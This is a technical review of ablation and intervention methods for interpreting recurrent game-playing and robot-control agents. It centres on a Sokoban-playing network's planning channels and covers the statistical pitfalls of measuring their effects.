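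The success rate can miss changes in an agent's actions. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) amplified single features (learned directions in a network's activations) in a network that controls a robot arm. On two simulated tasks, the arm lifted a bowl an average of 6.1 cm and 7.2 cm higher than usual, but it still succeeded in all 50 trials.

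### Confident agents and sensitive moments

Jucys and colleagues found that zeroing an output of VPT had a meaningful effect only when the agent was unsure whether to attack. In frames where the probability of attacking was close to 0% or 100%, zeroing even the most influential output made no real difference.

They saw almost the same pattern with log-probabilities and concluded that it isn't just due to how probabilities scale. This seems right for frames near 0%, but near 100% log-probabilities flatten out too. Suppose a removal lowers the log-odds of an action by 1. If the action started at 0.5, its probability falls to 0.27 and $\Delta_t$ is 0.62. If it started at 0.9999, it falls only to 0.9997 and $\Delta_t$ is about 0.0002. The channel contributed equally in both cases, so for a confident agent it is useful to report the change in log-odds alongside the other measures.

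The same issue affects one of the earliest tests of memory in a trained agent. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, trained agents with a 256-unit LSTM to play Atari video games. To see when memory mattered, they shrank the LSTM's cell state by 1% and measured how far the action scores moved:

$$S_t = \tfrac12\,\lVert u_t - u'_t\rVert^2,$$

where $u_t$ and $u'_t$ are the scores before and after the change, prior to their conversion into probabilities. (This measure has a quirk: if every score rises by the same amount, $S_t$ is positive although the probabilities haven't changed.) In Pong and Breakout, the policy was most sensitive just before the ball met the paddle. The pattern in Space Invaders was less clear.

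Greydanus and colleagues call their results preliminary. They point out that the policy might be most sensitive to any perturbation at that moment, so the results don't establish that the agents use memory to work out where the ball is going. One could check by making a comparable change to the encoded image at the same frames. If that produced the same peak, the timing would not be evidence of a special role for memory. Their change also affected all 256 units together and removed very little of the information in them, so it can't be used to rank single units.

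Both studies suggest that an effect's size depends heavily on the step as well as the component. Comparing different channels at the same step is therefore safer than comparing one channel's effects at different steps.

### Three routes to a later action

A removal can affect actions by three routes:

- **Direct:** within the same step, the altered channel changes other activations and, through them, the action scores.
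- **Memory:** the removal changes what the network stores, and the altered memory affects later steps.
- **Observation:** the agent makes a different move, so it sees a different board afterwards.

*Saliency as causality*, an unfinished draft about game-playing agents, uses the term "external memory" for the environment's role in carrying the effects of an agent's actions back to its network. For example, when an agent presses a light switch and then sees the light, the press causes the later visual activity, although no connection inside the network runs from one to the other.

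Which routes are open depends on how the experimenter runs the test:

| Type of run | Routes open at the first removal | Routes open at later steps |
|---|---|---|
| Replay, fresh removal at each step with memory reloaded | Direct | Direct |
| Replay, one-step removal, memory carried forward | Direct | Memory |
| Replay, removal for the whole episode, memory carried forward | Direct | Direct and memory |
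| Live, one-step removal | Direct | Memory and observation |
| Live, removal for the whole episode | Direct | All three |

If the environment isn't random, the altered agent in a live run sees what the intact agent saw until the removal changes a move. Until then, the live run matches the replay with memory carried forward. That replay can therefore identify the first changed move, and the live run, which takes more computation, is needed only to find out what happens next.

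To explain a single left move, the right test is usually to remove the channel only at that step, after running the earlier steps normally. This shows whether the network needed the channel at that step, given what it had already stored. But it can miss a channel that contributed earlier. If a channel helped form a plan at step 5 and other channels then stored that plan, removing the first channel at step 20 may not change the move.

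### How long a one-step removal lasts

Take the earlier example of a unit with a forget gate of 0.9, and suppose that it updates once per step:

$$c(t) = 0.9\,c(t-1) + 0.1.$$

It has settled at 1. If the experimenter sets it to zero once and then leaves it alone, its value $n$ steps later is $1 - 0.9^n$:

| Steps after the removal | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of $c$ | 0 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.90 |

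The unit takes seven steps to recover just over half its value. If the agent goes left only when $c$ is above 0.3, the removal changes the action at the step where it happens and at the next three. If an experimenter removed the unit at step 10 and again at step 15 of the same replay without reloading the memory, the second measurement would include some of the first removal's effect.

The recovery time depends on the forget gate $f$. The gap halves in $\log 0.5/\log f$ updates, which is 1 update for $f=0.5$, about 7 for $f=0.9$ and about 69 for $f=0.99$. The Sokoban agent updates its memory three times per step, so 7 updates would take a little over two steps. The real recovery could be faster or slower, because the agent's gates change with the board and the error may have spread to other channels.

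Some evidence suggests that trained agents tend to recover from small disturbances. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran pairs of rollouts that differed by a tiny perturbation. They treated the agent's memory and the environment as one state and measured the average of $\log(\delta_{t+1}/\delta_t)$, where $\delta_t$ is the distance between the two rollouts. A negative average means the rollouts converge. (In the one-unit example, the average is $\log 0.9$, or about −0.11.) The averages were mostly negative for trained agents and positive for randomly initialised networks, across mazes and video games.

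But these agents had repeated the same task many times and had settled into a regular cycle. Zeroing a whole channel is also a much larger change than the changes in that experiment. Even if a Sokoban agent's memory recovers quickly, the agent can't retrieve a box it has pushed into a corner.

### Does a replay predict live behaviour?

A replay can show an effect on the action scores that makes little difference to what the agent does. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, found this in networks that control robots from camera images and a written instruction. When they changed the instruction to name another object in the same scene and held the camera image fixed, the networks' intermediate action predictions changed. In live simulated runs, however, the four networks still went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials, and for the new one in at most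 13.0%. The change in the predictions was evidently too small, or of the wrong kind, to redirect the arm.

In *IMPACT-VLA*, Kim and Park (2026) compared the two approaches more directly. They ran a robot-control network on 30 simulated tasks, divided each task into phases, and replaced one kind of input, such as the wrist camera or the instruction, during one phase at a time. One method ranked the inputs by the immediate change in the action, and another by the fall in success when the robot ran live without them. Their own method also used live runs, but averaged each input's effect over many combinations of the others, as the Shapley value does.

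To test the rankings, Kim and Park removed the top-ranked inputs and ran the robot live again. A higher score means that the ranking found inputs whose removal did more damage:

| How the inputs were ranked | Damage score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Live runs, averaged over combinations | 0.810 | 0.746–0.861 |
| Live runs, one input removed at a time | 0.780 | 0.697–0.851 |
| Immediate change in action | 0.670 | 0.548–0.777 |
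| Random order | 0.278 | 0.228–0.325 |

The immediate change was a much better guide than chance, but clearly worse than the averaged live runs. This supports using replays to narrow down the candidate channels and live runs to check them, though the support is limited because Kim and Park removed inputs rather than internal channels and judged importance by success. An experimenter who wants to explain a single move, not whether the agent finishes the level, has less reason to prefer the live ranking.

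### Comparing rollouts that have diverged

Even with no channels removed, the agent may act differently each time it runs the same scene. Jucys and colleagues placed VPT in front of two villagers at equal distances and ran the scene about 100 times, sampling each action from the agent's probabilities. It went left about half the time and right about half the time. In several runs it ignored both villagers and headed for some trees, and once it turned around and left. A single rollout that ended differently after an ablation would therefore not show that the ablation had changed the agent's behaviour. Jucys and colleagues estimate that detecting a change could take hundreds or thousands of rollouts per ablation, so they relied on action probabilities.

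Comparing moves by step number can also easily overstate the difference between two rollouts. If the altered Sokoban agent wastes one move walking into a wall and then follows the original route exactly, the rest of its moves come one step late. The two lists of moves then disagree at many steps, even though the agent makes the same pushes in the same order. Comparing the order of the pushes avoids this problem.

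For agents that move through space, one can measure the distance between the original and altered paths. *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026) adds up the differences in position and heading along the two paths. Kim and Park used the distance between the robot's gripper positions at the same time step, so a delay also counts as a deviation. Among pairs of inputs that seemed partly redundant, they found that in 62.5% of cases on average, the later input made up for the loss of the earlier one by restoring success but not the original path.

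A related measure is which behaviour the altered run resembles more closely. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, recorded a robot network's activations during one task and inserted them at every step of another. They then checked which task's original actions the new actions were closer to. In one network, the behaviour was closer to the first task's in 99.6% of episodes. This check is useful when the replacement value comes from another rollout, because it can show that the agent has started following that rollout's plan. The experimenter has to decide how to count near-ties, which made up 0.3% of steps in one of their networks and 60.0% in another. The two rollouts may also differ in length. Grant and colleagues stopped inserting when the recording ran out.

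With a recurrent agent, there is a neater way to deal with divergence. The experimenter can run the intact network alongside the altered agent and give it the same observations, while only the altered agent controls the moves. The two networks then face the same board at every step, even after the rollout has left its original course. Together with the ordinary replay, this gives four combinations. Suppose the log-odds of going left at step 20 are:

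| Network | Observations from the intact rollout | Observations from the altered rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Altered | 1.5 | −1.5 |

Removing the channel lowers the log-odds by 3.5 in total, from 2.0 to −1.5. Altering the network alone lowers them by 0.5, and changing the observations alone lowers them by 1.5. The remaining 1.5 appears only when both change, perhaps because the altered network works poorly on the unfamiliar board.

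Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, met the same problem when they split the effect of an action into a part that passes through later decisions and a part that passes through the environment. They measure the second part in reverse, as the amount of the effect that would disappear if the environment had not changed, so the two parts add up to the whole effect. In a simulated medical case, a different treatment would have raised the chance of success by 0.82, of which 0.374 came through later decisions and 0.446 through the patient's condition.

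In the Sokoban example, the same approach attributes 0.5 to the network and 3.0 to the observations. Starting with the observations instead attributes 2.0 to the network and 1.5 to the observations. Both splits are correct, so a claim about how much of an effect "went through memory" should include the order. Comparing across boards is also complicated because "left" may be a push on one board and an ordinary step on the other. Comparing the two networks on the same board avoids this problem.

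### Pairing levels and random seeds

The intact and altered agents should play the same levels, because the choice of level affects the outcome far more than most removals do. Suppose the intact agent solves 80% of levels and the altered agent 77%. With 500 different levels for each agent, the standard error of the difference is about 2.6 percentage points, so a fall of 3 points could easily be chance. If both agents instead play the same 500 levels, the altered agent might fail 4% that the intact agent solves and solve 1% that the intact agent fails. The fall is still 3 points, but the standard error is only about 1 point.

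If the agents always take their most likely action and the environment isn't random, one run per level is enough, and any difference comes from the removal. But this greedy choice hides changes that don't alter the top action. If removing a channel lowered the probability of left from 0.9 to 0.6, a greedy agent would still go left, while an agent that samples its actions would choose another action four times as often. It makes sense to test the agent the way it normally acts.

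When actions are sampled, the experimenter should draw one random number between 0 and 1 at each step and use it to pick both agents' actions from their respective probabilities. Agents with similar probabilities will then usually take the same action. Repeating the intact runs with new seeds shows how much the rollouts vary without any removal.

### Random channels and multiple tests

Live runs also need a comparison with other channels. Jin and colleagues zeroed single features while the robot acted, comparing selected features with random ones. In one robot network, zeroing the selected features lowered the success rate by 19.2 percentage points on average, while zeroing random ones raised it by 0.7. In part of another network, zeroing random features lowered the success rate by between 0.7 and 23.4 points depending on the layer, so a baseline from a different layer than the selected features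 could be badly misleading.

The Sokoban agent has only 32 channels per layer, so the experimenter can test all of them and see how the channel of interest compares with the rest. When comparing groups, the experimenter should use a baseline with the same number of channels, as in the group removals by Taufeeque and colleagues.

The measured effect also depends on whether we count any change in output or only changes in the behaviour under study. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) removed a random direction from a language model's activations as a control. This altered 42 of 50 responses but had almost no effect on the behaviour under study, which appeared in 19 responses, compared with 21 before.

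Testing all 96 channels at the usual 5% level would produce about five false positives even if no channel had any effect. Testing each channel separately for each of the four moves raises the expected number to about 19. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.05/384, or about 0.00013. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of false positives among the reported findings.

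*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a famous study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis, run without correcting for multiple comparisons, found brain regions that seemed to respond to human emotions.

These calculations also go wrong if they treat every step as independent evidence. Fifty steps from one rollout share a board and a memory, so the level is the better unit. Kim and Park treated each task as one unit and estimated their uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole tasks. It also helps to choose the channels on one set of levels and measure their effects on another, because the channel with the largest effect in any sample probably ranks first partly by chance. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* used 500 sentence pairs to select the units and another 500 to test them.

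Even after correcting for multiple tests, the experimenter has to decide what counts as no effect. In a replay, zeroing a channel nearly always changes the probabilities slightly, so with enough levels almost every channel will have an effect significantly different from zero. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running the same analysis on a network with random weights. For an agent, that would show how large an effect comes from the architecture alone. An untrained agent rarely gets far enough in Sokoban to face the same decisions, but the experimenter can replay the trained agent's recorded observations to it.

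## What channel interventions showed in a Sokoban-playing agent

The weights of the Sokoban agent are public, and replaying a level with each of its 96 channels removed in turn would take little computing time. Even so, there appears to be no published table of how the agent's moves change when an experimenter filters out each channel. The closest evidence comes from the 2025 study in which Taufeeque and colleagues labelled the channels by hand, deleted the memory of whole groups of them, and set channels to chosen values to change the agent's moves. (Taufeeque and colleagues presented the final version at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026.)

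### The channel groups

To label a channel, they watched its hidden map while the agent played, guessed what it was for, and then tested the guess. They ended up with seven groups:

| Group | What the channels mark | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Box-movement | Squares from which a box will later move in one direction | 20 |
| Agent-movement | Squares from which the agent will later move in one direction | 10 |
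| Combined | Later moves in two or more directions | 29 |
| Grid next action | The agent's next move, at the agent's own square | 4 |
| Pooled next action | The agent's next move, at every square | 4 |
| Entity | Mostly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent | 8 |
| Unlabelled | Unclear | 21 |

The box-movement, agent-movement and combined channels make up the 59 path channels, which together hold the agent's plan. The other 37 are non-path channels. For the channels that stand for a single direction, the labels are as follows, with an asterisk for those that hold longer-term plans:

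| Direction | Box-movement | Agent-movement | Grid next action | Pooled next action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | L0H13, L0H24*, L2H6 | L0H18, L1H5, L1H29 | L2H28 | L2H29 |
| Down | L0H2, L0H14*, L0H20*, L1H14*, L1H17, L1H19 | L0H10, L1H18 | L2H4 | L2H8 |
| Left | L0H23*, L0H31, L1H11, L1H27, L2H20 | L2H31 | L2H23 | L2H27 |
| Right | L0H9, L0H17, L1H13, L1H15*, L2H9*, L2H15 | L1H21, L1H28, L2H5, L2H21* | L2H26 | L2H3 |

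If the agent goes left, eight of the 96 channels are obvious candidates for the cause. Some of the combined channels could also matter. For example, L1H4 is high where a box will move left and low where a box will move right.

The long-term channels exist because two boxes may have to cross the same square in different directions. Suppose the first box will go right from a square and a later box will go down from it. Until the first push happens, L0H9, the short-term channel for right, suppresses L1H17, the short-term channel for down, by keeping its input gate low. Meanwhile, the long-term channel L0H14 stores the later push. After the first push, L0H9 becomes inactive at that square and the information about the down push moves into L1H17. Removing L0H14 before the first push should therefore disrupt the later push without changing the current move, an effect that a test of single moves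 could easily miss.

Short-term box channels predict box movement over the next ten steps, and long-term channels predict moves up to about 50 steps ahead. Taufeeque and colleagues measured an AUC above 95%, which means that a square where the move will happen has a stronger signal than a square where it won't more than 95% of the time.

### How good are the labels?

As a check on the labels, Taufeeque and colleagues tried to predict each channel's values using linear regression. They gave the regression five facts about the current board, such as where the boxes and empty targets are, and 12 facts about the agent's and boxes' future moves. They then repeated it with the board facts alone. The average correlations between predicted and actual values were:

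| Group | Board and future moves | Board only |
|---|---|---|
| Box-movement | 0.66 | 0.21 |
| Agent-movement, with both next-action groups | 0.51 | 0.13 |
| Combined | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| Entity | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Unlabelled | 0.40 | 0.16 |

The future moves improve the fit a great deal for the box and agent channels and very little for the entity channels, as the labels would suggest. The correlations are far from 1, partly because a linear fit to the moves the agent eventually makes can't account for plans it considers and drops. They also vary a lot between channels, with 0.99 for L1H10, an entity channel, and 0.09 for L0H27, which has no label.

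Future moves also help to predict the unlabelled channels, raising the correlation from 0.16 to 0.40, so these channels apparently contain some of the plan as well. The informal notes on individual channels also suggest this. The note for L0H0 reads "some box-left-moves?", and the note for L2H19 mentions future agent moves but describes them as unclear. Not every channel in the other groups fits its label neatly either. L2H17 is in the combined group, but it responds mainly to targets and only weakly to the future positions of boxes.

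It isn't clear how much the unlabelled channels matter. In their list of groups, Taufeeque and colleagues describe these channels as not very useful, but elsewhere they call them heuristics and write that they are sometimes important and seem to be used on harder levels. They are confident that the unlabelled channels affect the action only through the short-term path channels, because several short-term path channels predict the next action with an AUC above 99%. This argument seems weak, because a channel can predict the action almost perfectly even if other channels also affect it directly. Two of the unlabelled channels, L2H10 and L2H19, are in the top layer, whose hidden maps all go straight to the action head. Removing those two at the last tick would be a simple test of whether they affect the action directly.

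### From a planned push to a move

Taufeeque and colleagues traced how a plan becomes a move by examining the network's weights and plotting how much each channel contributes to the gates of others. A plan starts from the encoded image, where some kernels respond to a box a few squares away and begin a route forward from it, while others respond to a target and begin a route back from it. Recurrent kernels then extend these routes in a straight line, one square at a time, and weaker kernels add turns. Negative contributions stop the extension at walls and targets.

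Suppose the plan is now to push a box down. The move passes through four channels:

1. L1H17 marks the square from which the box will go down. It does so with a negative value.
2. L1H18, an agent-movement channel, copies the mark one square higher, because the agent has to stand above the box to push it down. The agent-movement channels also have their own extension kernels, which fill in the agent's walk to the box.
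3. L2H4, the grid next-action channel for down, picks out the one mark that matters now. L1H18 may have marks all over the board, one for every down move the agent expects to make. At the agent's own square, L2H4's forget gate receives an extra positive contribution, some of it from L2H27 in its first-tick role as a marker of the agent's position. The agent-movement channels for other directions push the other way. By the second tick, L2H4 is high at the agent's square if the next move is down.
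4. L2H8, the pooled next-action channel for down, receives the maximum of L2H4's map over the whole board. By the last tick it is high at every square, and the action head then gives down the highest score.

After the move, the encoder detects the agent and the box in their new positions, and its contribution to the path channels has the opposite sign from the plan's. This erases the mark for the move just made, and the next mark along the route can take its place.

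The route suggests which channels to zero and when. Pooled values arrive one tick late, so zeroing L2H4 at the second tick should stop its signal from reaching L2H8, but zeroing it only at the last tick should be too late. Zeroing L1H17 at the last tick should have little effect on the current move because the copy in L1H18 already exists. These predictions follow from the wiring and still need to be tested.

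The evidence also varies from link to link. The kernels that copy box plans to agent plans are visible in the weights, which are the same on every level. But the weights show only what one channel can pass to another. Whether the signal is large enough to matter depends on the activations. The published example of the last links is a single down move at the fourth observation of one level.

### Deleting what the channels remember

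To find out which channels the agent relies on for its memory, Taufeeque and colleagues used a method they call single-step cache ablation. It replaces a channel's memory with what the channel would have contained if the level had started one step ago. Write $s_{t-1}$ for the agent's memory before step $t$, and $U(x, s)$ for the memory that the network produces from observation $x$ and previous memory $s$. For a group of channels $G$, the altered memory is

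$$
s'_{t-1,k} =
\begin{cases}
U(x_{t-1}, \mathbf 0)_k & \text{if } k \in G\\
s_{t-1,k} & \text{otherwise.}
\end{cases}
$$

At step 20, for example, a long-term channel may hold a route that the network worked out over many steps. The experimenter shows the board from step 19 to a second copy of the network, which starts with an empty memory and has only three ticks to work on the board. The experimenter then replaces the channel's value with the value from this copy, and the channel takes part in step 20 as usual.

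This removes much less than zeroing the channel does. A channel that marks the targets loses almost nothing, because the network can recompute their positions from a single observation of the board. A channel loses a lot if its content took several steps to build up.

On medium levels, the results were:

| Channels whose memory they deleted | Number | Fall in solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| All path channels | 59 | 57.6% ± 2.8 |
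| A random subset of the path channels | 37 | 41.3% ± 2.4 |
| All non-path channels | 37 | 10.5% ± 1.9 |

The drops are relative to the intact agent's solve rate of 76.6% on medium levels. The agent would therefore still solve about 32% of these levels without the older memory in the path channels, and about 69% without the older memory in the other channels.

The random subset controls for the number of channels. Each group had 37, but deleting the memory of the path channels did about four times as much damage as deleting that of the random subset. This is good evidence that the path channels hold most of what the agent carries over from earlier steps. It also fits the gate experiments, in which the agent still played fairly well after its cell state was ablated, since the hidden maps of the path channels remained.

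The non-path channels can still matter for choosing moves despite the 10.5% figure, because they include all eight next-action channels, which the agent's moves pass through at every step. But the network recomputes the next action each time, so the older memory in those channels matters little. Zeroing them at the last tick would be a different experiment and could well severely damage the agent's performance.

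The table also doesn't show what any single channel does. The average fall is about 1% per path channel (57.6% divided by 59), but a few channels might account for most of the total, and some might have no effect unless others are removed too. The test measured only whether the agent solved the level, not which moves it made.

### Two notes about removing one channel

The only traces of single-channel removal are two remarks in the informal notes that Taufeeque and colleagues made on each channel.

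The first note is about L1H10, the entity channel whose values the regression predicted almost perfectly. It responds to targets and boxes, with some signal for the agent's future positions. According to the note, it is a very important feature, and 18 of 20 levels changed after ablation. The second note is about L1H9, a combined channel that marks future positions, mostly for down moves, and seems to include alternative routes. Ablating it made solutions slightly longer on some levels.

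The note on L1H10 reports a striking result but omits most of what a reader needs to interpret it. It does not give the replacement value or define "changed", which could mean anything from one different move to a failed level. It also does not compare L1H10 with other channels, so 18 out of 20 could be exceptional or ordinary.

The note is consistent with the cache ablation, though the two seem to conflict at first. L1H10 belongs to the non-path group, and deleting that whole group's memory reduced the number of levels the agent solved by only about a tenth. The network probably needs the target locations at every step but doesn't need to store them, because each observation includes them. An experimenter would therefore discover that the agent uses L1H10 by removing the channel, but would probably miss this by deleting only its memory.

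The intervention on L1H9 evidently changed the agent's actions, but the agent still solved the levels, so the solve rate alone would not have shown the effect.

Taufeeque and colleagues also tried automated circuit discovery, which removes connections between a network's components one at a time and keeps those whose removal matters. They list it with network pruning and sparse autoencoders among the methods that did not work well on this agent, but they give no figures for it.

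### Setting channels to change the move

The opposite experiment keeps the channels but sets them to values that should make the agent act differently. Taufeeque and colleagues collected 10,000 transitions (single steps of play) and edited the channels according to their labels. For instance, making the agent go left through the box-movement channels requires raising L1H27 at the correct square but lowering L1H11 and L2H20, which mark left pushes with negative values. An edit succeeded if the agent then took the intended move instead of its original one.

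They compared the results with scores from the 2024 study by Taufeeque and colleagues, who had edited the same network using probes:

| What they edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Pooled next-action channels | 99.7% ± 0.2 |
| Grid next-action channels | 98.9% ± 0.4 |
| Box- and agent-movement channels together | 88.1% ± 1.9 |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% ± 2.1 |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% ± 2.1 |
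| Activations chosen by a box-movement probe | 82.5% ± 2.5 |
| Activations chosen by an agent-movement probe | 20.7% ± 0.7 |

These scores measure sufficiency, so they don't show that the agent needed a group of channels for its original move. Taufeeque and colleagues write that the test verifies that the next-action channels are "completely responsible" for the next action, which is a stronger claim than the result supports. If some other channel in the top layer also contributed to the score for left, a strong enough edit to the pooled channels could override it, and the success rate would still be close to 100%. Showing complete responsibility would require removing the next-action channels and finding that the head could no longer determine the move.

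The high scores for the next-action channels are also less informative about planning than they look. The head receives these pooled channels directly, after the rest of the network has finished, so editing them can change the action without explaining what the agent was planning. The box-movement score is more informative because those channels are further from the output, and an edit to them has to pass through the remaining computation before it affects the action.

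The way of counting successes matters as well. Any alternative move counted, so the experimenters could try each of the three directions that the agent had not chosen, and one success was enough. The 2024 study shows how much difference this makes. Taufeeque and colleagues reported both this best-case score and an average over the directions:

| Probe | Average over directions | Any direction counts |
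|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Agent movement | 7.1% | 20.7% |

The best-case score also excluded edits that would cause obvious deadlocks, such as pushing a box against a wall it would later have to leave. The agent tended to resist these edits, even though it followed others. There is a reasonable case for excluding them if the question is whether the network uses the plan at all, but the average is a better measure of whether the channels control one particular move.

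Counting any direction also makes it easier to succeed by accident. Suppose an edit only confused the agent, so that it took each of the four moves a quarter of the time. The edit for any one direction would then succeed 25% of the time, and at least one of the three edits would succeed about 58% of the time ($1 - 0.75^3$). Strong probe edits did sometimes make the agent act at random. Confusion can't explain scores of 86% or 99%, but it could in principle produce the 53.2% for agent-movement channels. A control with edits of the same size to randomly chosen channels would therefore be useful.

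### Why the agent-movement score is lower

When the agent is pushing a box, the agent-movement channels mostly copy the plan in the box-movement channels. Editing the copy leaves the original plan in place, so the network can restore the old move. When the agent is only walking, there is no box plan for that step, and the agent-movement channels determine where it goes. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the lower score to this, and note that they did not restrict the test to steps without a push.

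Scoring walking and pushing steps separately would show whether this explanation is right. If the edits always worked on walking steps and never on pushing steps, a score of 53.2% would mean that 46.8% of the transitions were pushes. If pushes were rarer than that, the edits must also have failed on some walking steps.

Two toy levels from the 2024 study support the general idea. In one, the agent could reach a box by either of two equally good paths. Without intervention, it took three steps to the right, then turned back and went left. When Taufeeque and colleagues used the agent-movement probe on the first step to impose one of the paths, the agent stuck to it. The agent-movement probe had less influence on levels where there were several ways to push the box, and the box-movement probe worked better there.

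In the other level, which was nearly empty, they made edits with the box-movement probe that steered the agent through the first four steps of an unnecessarily long route. On the fifth step, without an edit, the agent found a shorter route and took it. An edit can therefore be enough to determine the current move but barely affect later ones, and an experimenter who tested only the final outcome might conclude that it had done nothing.

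### Are channels better handles than probes?

A probe edit changes many channels at once. If $p$ is the probe's list of weights for one direction and $h$ is the list of activations at a square, the 2024 method changes the activations to

$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p\rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - p\cdot h).$$

This is the smallest change that raises the probe's output for that direction to at least $\alpha$. The experimenters also set the outputs for the other directions to zero. The direction probes take in 192 numbers at each square, from the hidden and cell states of all three layers, so the edit can change any of them. An edit by channel label changes only the channels in the chosen group.

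For agent movement, the channel edits scored 53.2%, against 20.7% for the trained probe. For box movement, the gap of 3.8 percentage points is only slightly larger than its margin of error. The comparison is also imperfect because the 2024 study concentrated on hard levels, while the 2025 study used medium levels by default. Still, the scores suggest that the hand-made labels are at least as good a guide to control as a trained probe, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to know what a channel does before removing it.

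Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that the probe edits failed partly because they changed only the current square. The old plan remained at the other squares and contradicted the edit. Channel edits at one square would have the same problem. In another test, they avoided it by writing partial routes into the agent's memory before it moved.

This test used a level with two routes from a box to a target, one 13 squares long and the other seven. The researchers set the starting memory so that each route was two squares short of completion. The network finished both and kept the longer one, because the longer route's activation was stronger when it reached the target. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one two, the network kept the shorter one. The agent normally seems to prefer short routes, but the test suggests this is a side effect of growing plans one square at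 a time, since short plans usually connect first. Removing a channel from this agent could hardly have revealed the reason for this apparent preference.

### Forcing the network to ignore a wall

A search sometimes leads to a dead end, and the network then has to abandon part of its plan. Taufeeque and colleagues studied how it does this on a 20×20 level of their own design. (The action head only accepts 10×10 boards, so on larger boards they replace it with a small probe that has 135 parameters and agrees with the head on 77.9% of moves.)

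On this level, the network extends a route back from the target until it reaches a junction, where the route can continue straight or turn. The kernels for straight lines are stronger, so the route continues straight, hits a wall, turns, and follows the long-term box-right channel L2H9 into a second wall. There, the output gate of L2H9 is strongly negative, which makes the hidden value negative too. The extension kernels that built the route then carry the negative value back along it. This weakens the route as far as the junction, so the alternative turn becomes stronger and connects with the route coming from the box.

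A test of this account replaced L2H9's values at the wall squares with their absolute values, so that −0.8 would become 0.8. The route no longer weakened. By step 9, when the intact network had found the correct plan, the altered network planned a route straight through the wall.

In the slides for their conference talk on *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues describe this as ablating the negative activations, but the edit replaces them with positive values of the same size. A negative value at a wall signals to the rest of the network that the route is bad, so the edit removes that signal and inserts one that the route is good, a mixture that Li and Janson call deletion and spoofing. Setting the values to zero would show whether losing the warning is enough to stop the network from backtracking.

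Taufeeque and colleagues then repeated the edit on steps from 512 levels. They selected cases in which a mark in a path channel had lost more than half its strength in one step, just after a neighbouring square had gone negative. They forced the negative value positive and counted a success if the mark no longer weakened:

| Type of path channel | Success |
|---|---|
| Long-term | 85.1% ± 5.0 |
| Short-term | 48.9% ± 3.3 |

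In long-term channels, the plan usually weakened because of the negative value at the neighbouring square, though the same reservation about inserting a positive value applies. In short-term channels, the edit failed slightly more often than it worked. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that negative values in these channels also contribute to the competition between directions and help the agent avoid deadlocks. A mark could therefore weaken for a reason unrelated to the neighbouring square. They expect that excluding such cases would raise the score, which seems plausible, but they did not test it.

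This larger test measures the strength of a mark in the plan, not the agent's moves. A plan for a push 30 steps away can survive or disappear without affecting what the agent does now. The evidence of an effect on behaviour comes from the single large level.

In another experiment, changing the weights between channels made the agent better instead of worse. The unaltered network fails on long zigzag levels of size 16×16 and above because marks fade as the extension kernels pass them along. Multiplying the recurrent weights by 1.2 let it solve such levels up to 25×25. This improvement is valuable evidence because a predicted gain is much harder to get by accident than damage, which almost any disturbance can cause.

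### Other training runs

All of these results come from one trained network, so they don't show whether another training run would produce the same kinds of channel. Even if it did, there is no reason for channel 27 of the top layer to signal left again, because each run starts from different random weights.

Taufeeque and colleagues examined four more networks that they had trained from different random starting points. In each one, the channels for a given direction strengthened themselves and suppressed those for other directions, as in the main network. They did not repeat the cache ablation, the channel edits or the backtracking test on these networks. This training therefore seems to produce the pattern of connections regularly, but figures such as 57.6% or 86.3% could be rather different in another network trained the same way.

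The 2024 study gives weaker evidence about other architectures. Taufeeque and colleagues trained probes for box movement on a smaller agent, DRC(1,1), which has one layer and one tick, and on a ResNet, a deep convolutional network without memory. The probes reached F1 scores (a measure of accuracy that balances missed moves against false alarms) of 72.3% on DRC(1,1) and 84.5% on the ResNet, compared with 86.4% on the main agent. Both networks evidently contain information about future pushes, but the scores don't show whether they keep it in separate, removable channels. The ResNet also has to rebuild its plan from the board at every step.

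Taufeeque and colleagues call their account partial and warn that other architectures or games might lead to quite different algorithms. They can't yet explain how the agent decides to leave one box partway along its route, push another, and return to the first, which it sometimes does to save walking. They also found that moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can switch the network to a different plan for no apparent reason. In those cases, the labels would identify the channels that carry the chosen plan to the action head, but not the channels that caused the network to choose it.

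## Single-unit removal in other trained networks

The most complete set of single-unit removals from a recurrent agent covers eight neurons in a network that steers a simulated car. Researchers have removed cells one at a time from larger LSTMs, but those networks made predictions and did not act. Nobody seems to have published a test of every memory unit in an LSTM agent.

### LSTMs that make predictions

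Hasani, Amini and colleagues (2018), in *Response Characterization for Auditing Cell Dynamics in Long Short-term Memory Networks*, removed single cells from four trained LSTMs with 128 cells each. One classified handwritten digits from their pixels, one forecast stock prices, one forecast carbon dioxide levels, and one classified the structure of proteins. They measured the damage by the rise in prediction error. None of the networks acted in an environment, so a wrong output couldn't change the next input.

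They wanted to know whether they could predict a cell's importance without removing it. They isolated each cell with its own weights and measured how far its output moved when the input jumped from 0 to 1, and how widely it swung when the input was a sine wave. Cells with strong responses should matter more.

In the digit and carbon dioxide networks, removing the strongest responders did the most damage. In the stock network, removing units at the extremes of the ranking did more damage. In the protein network, removing any one cell produced about the same error.

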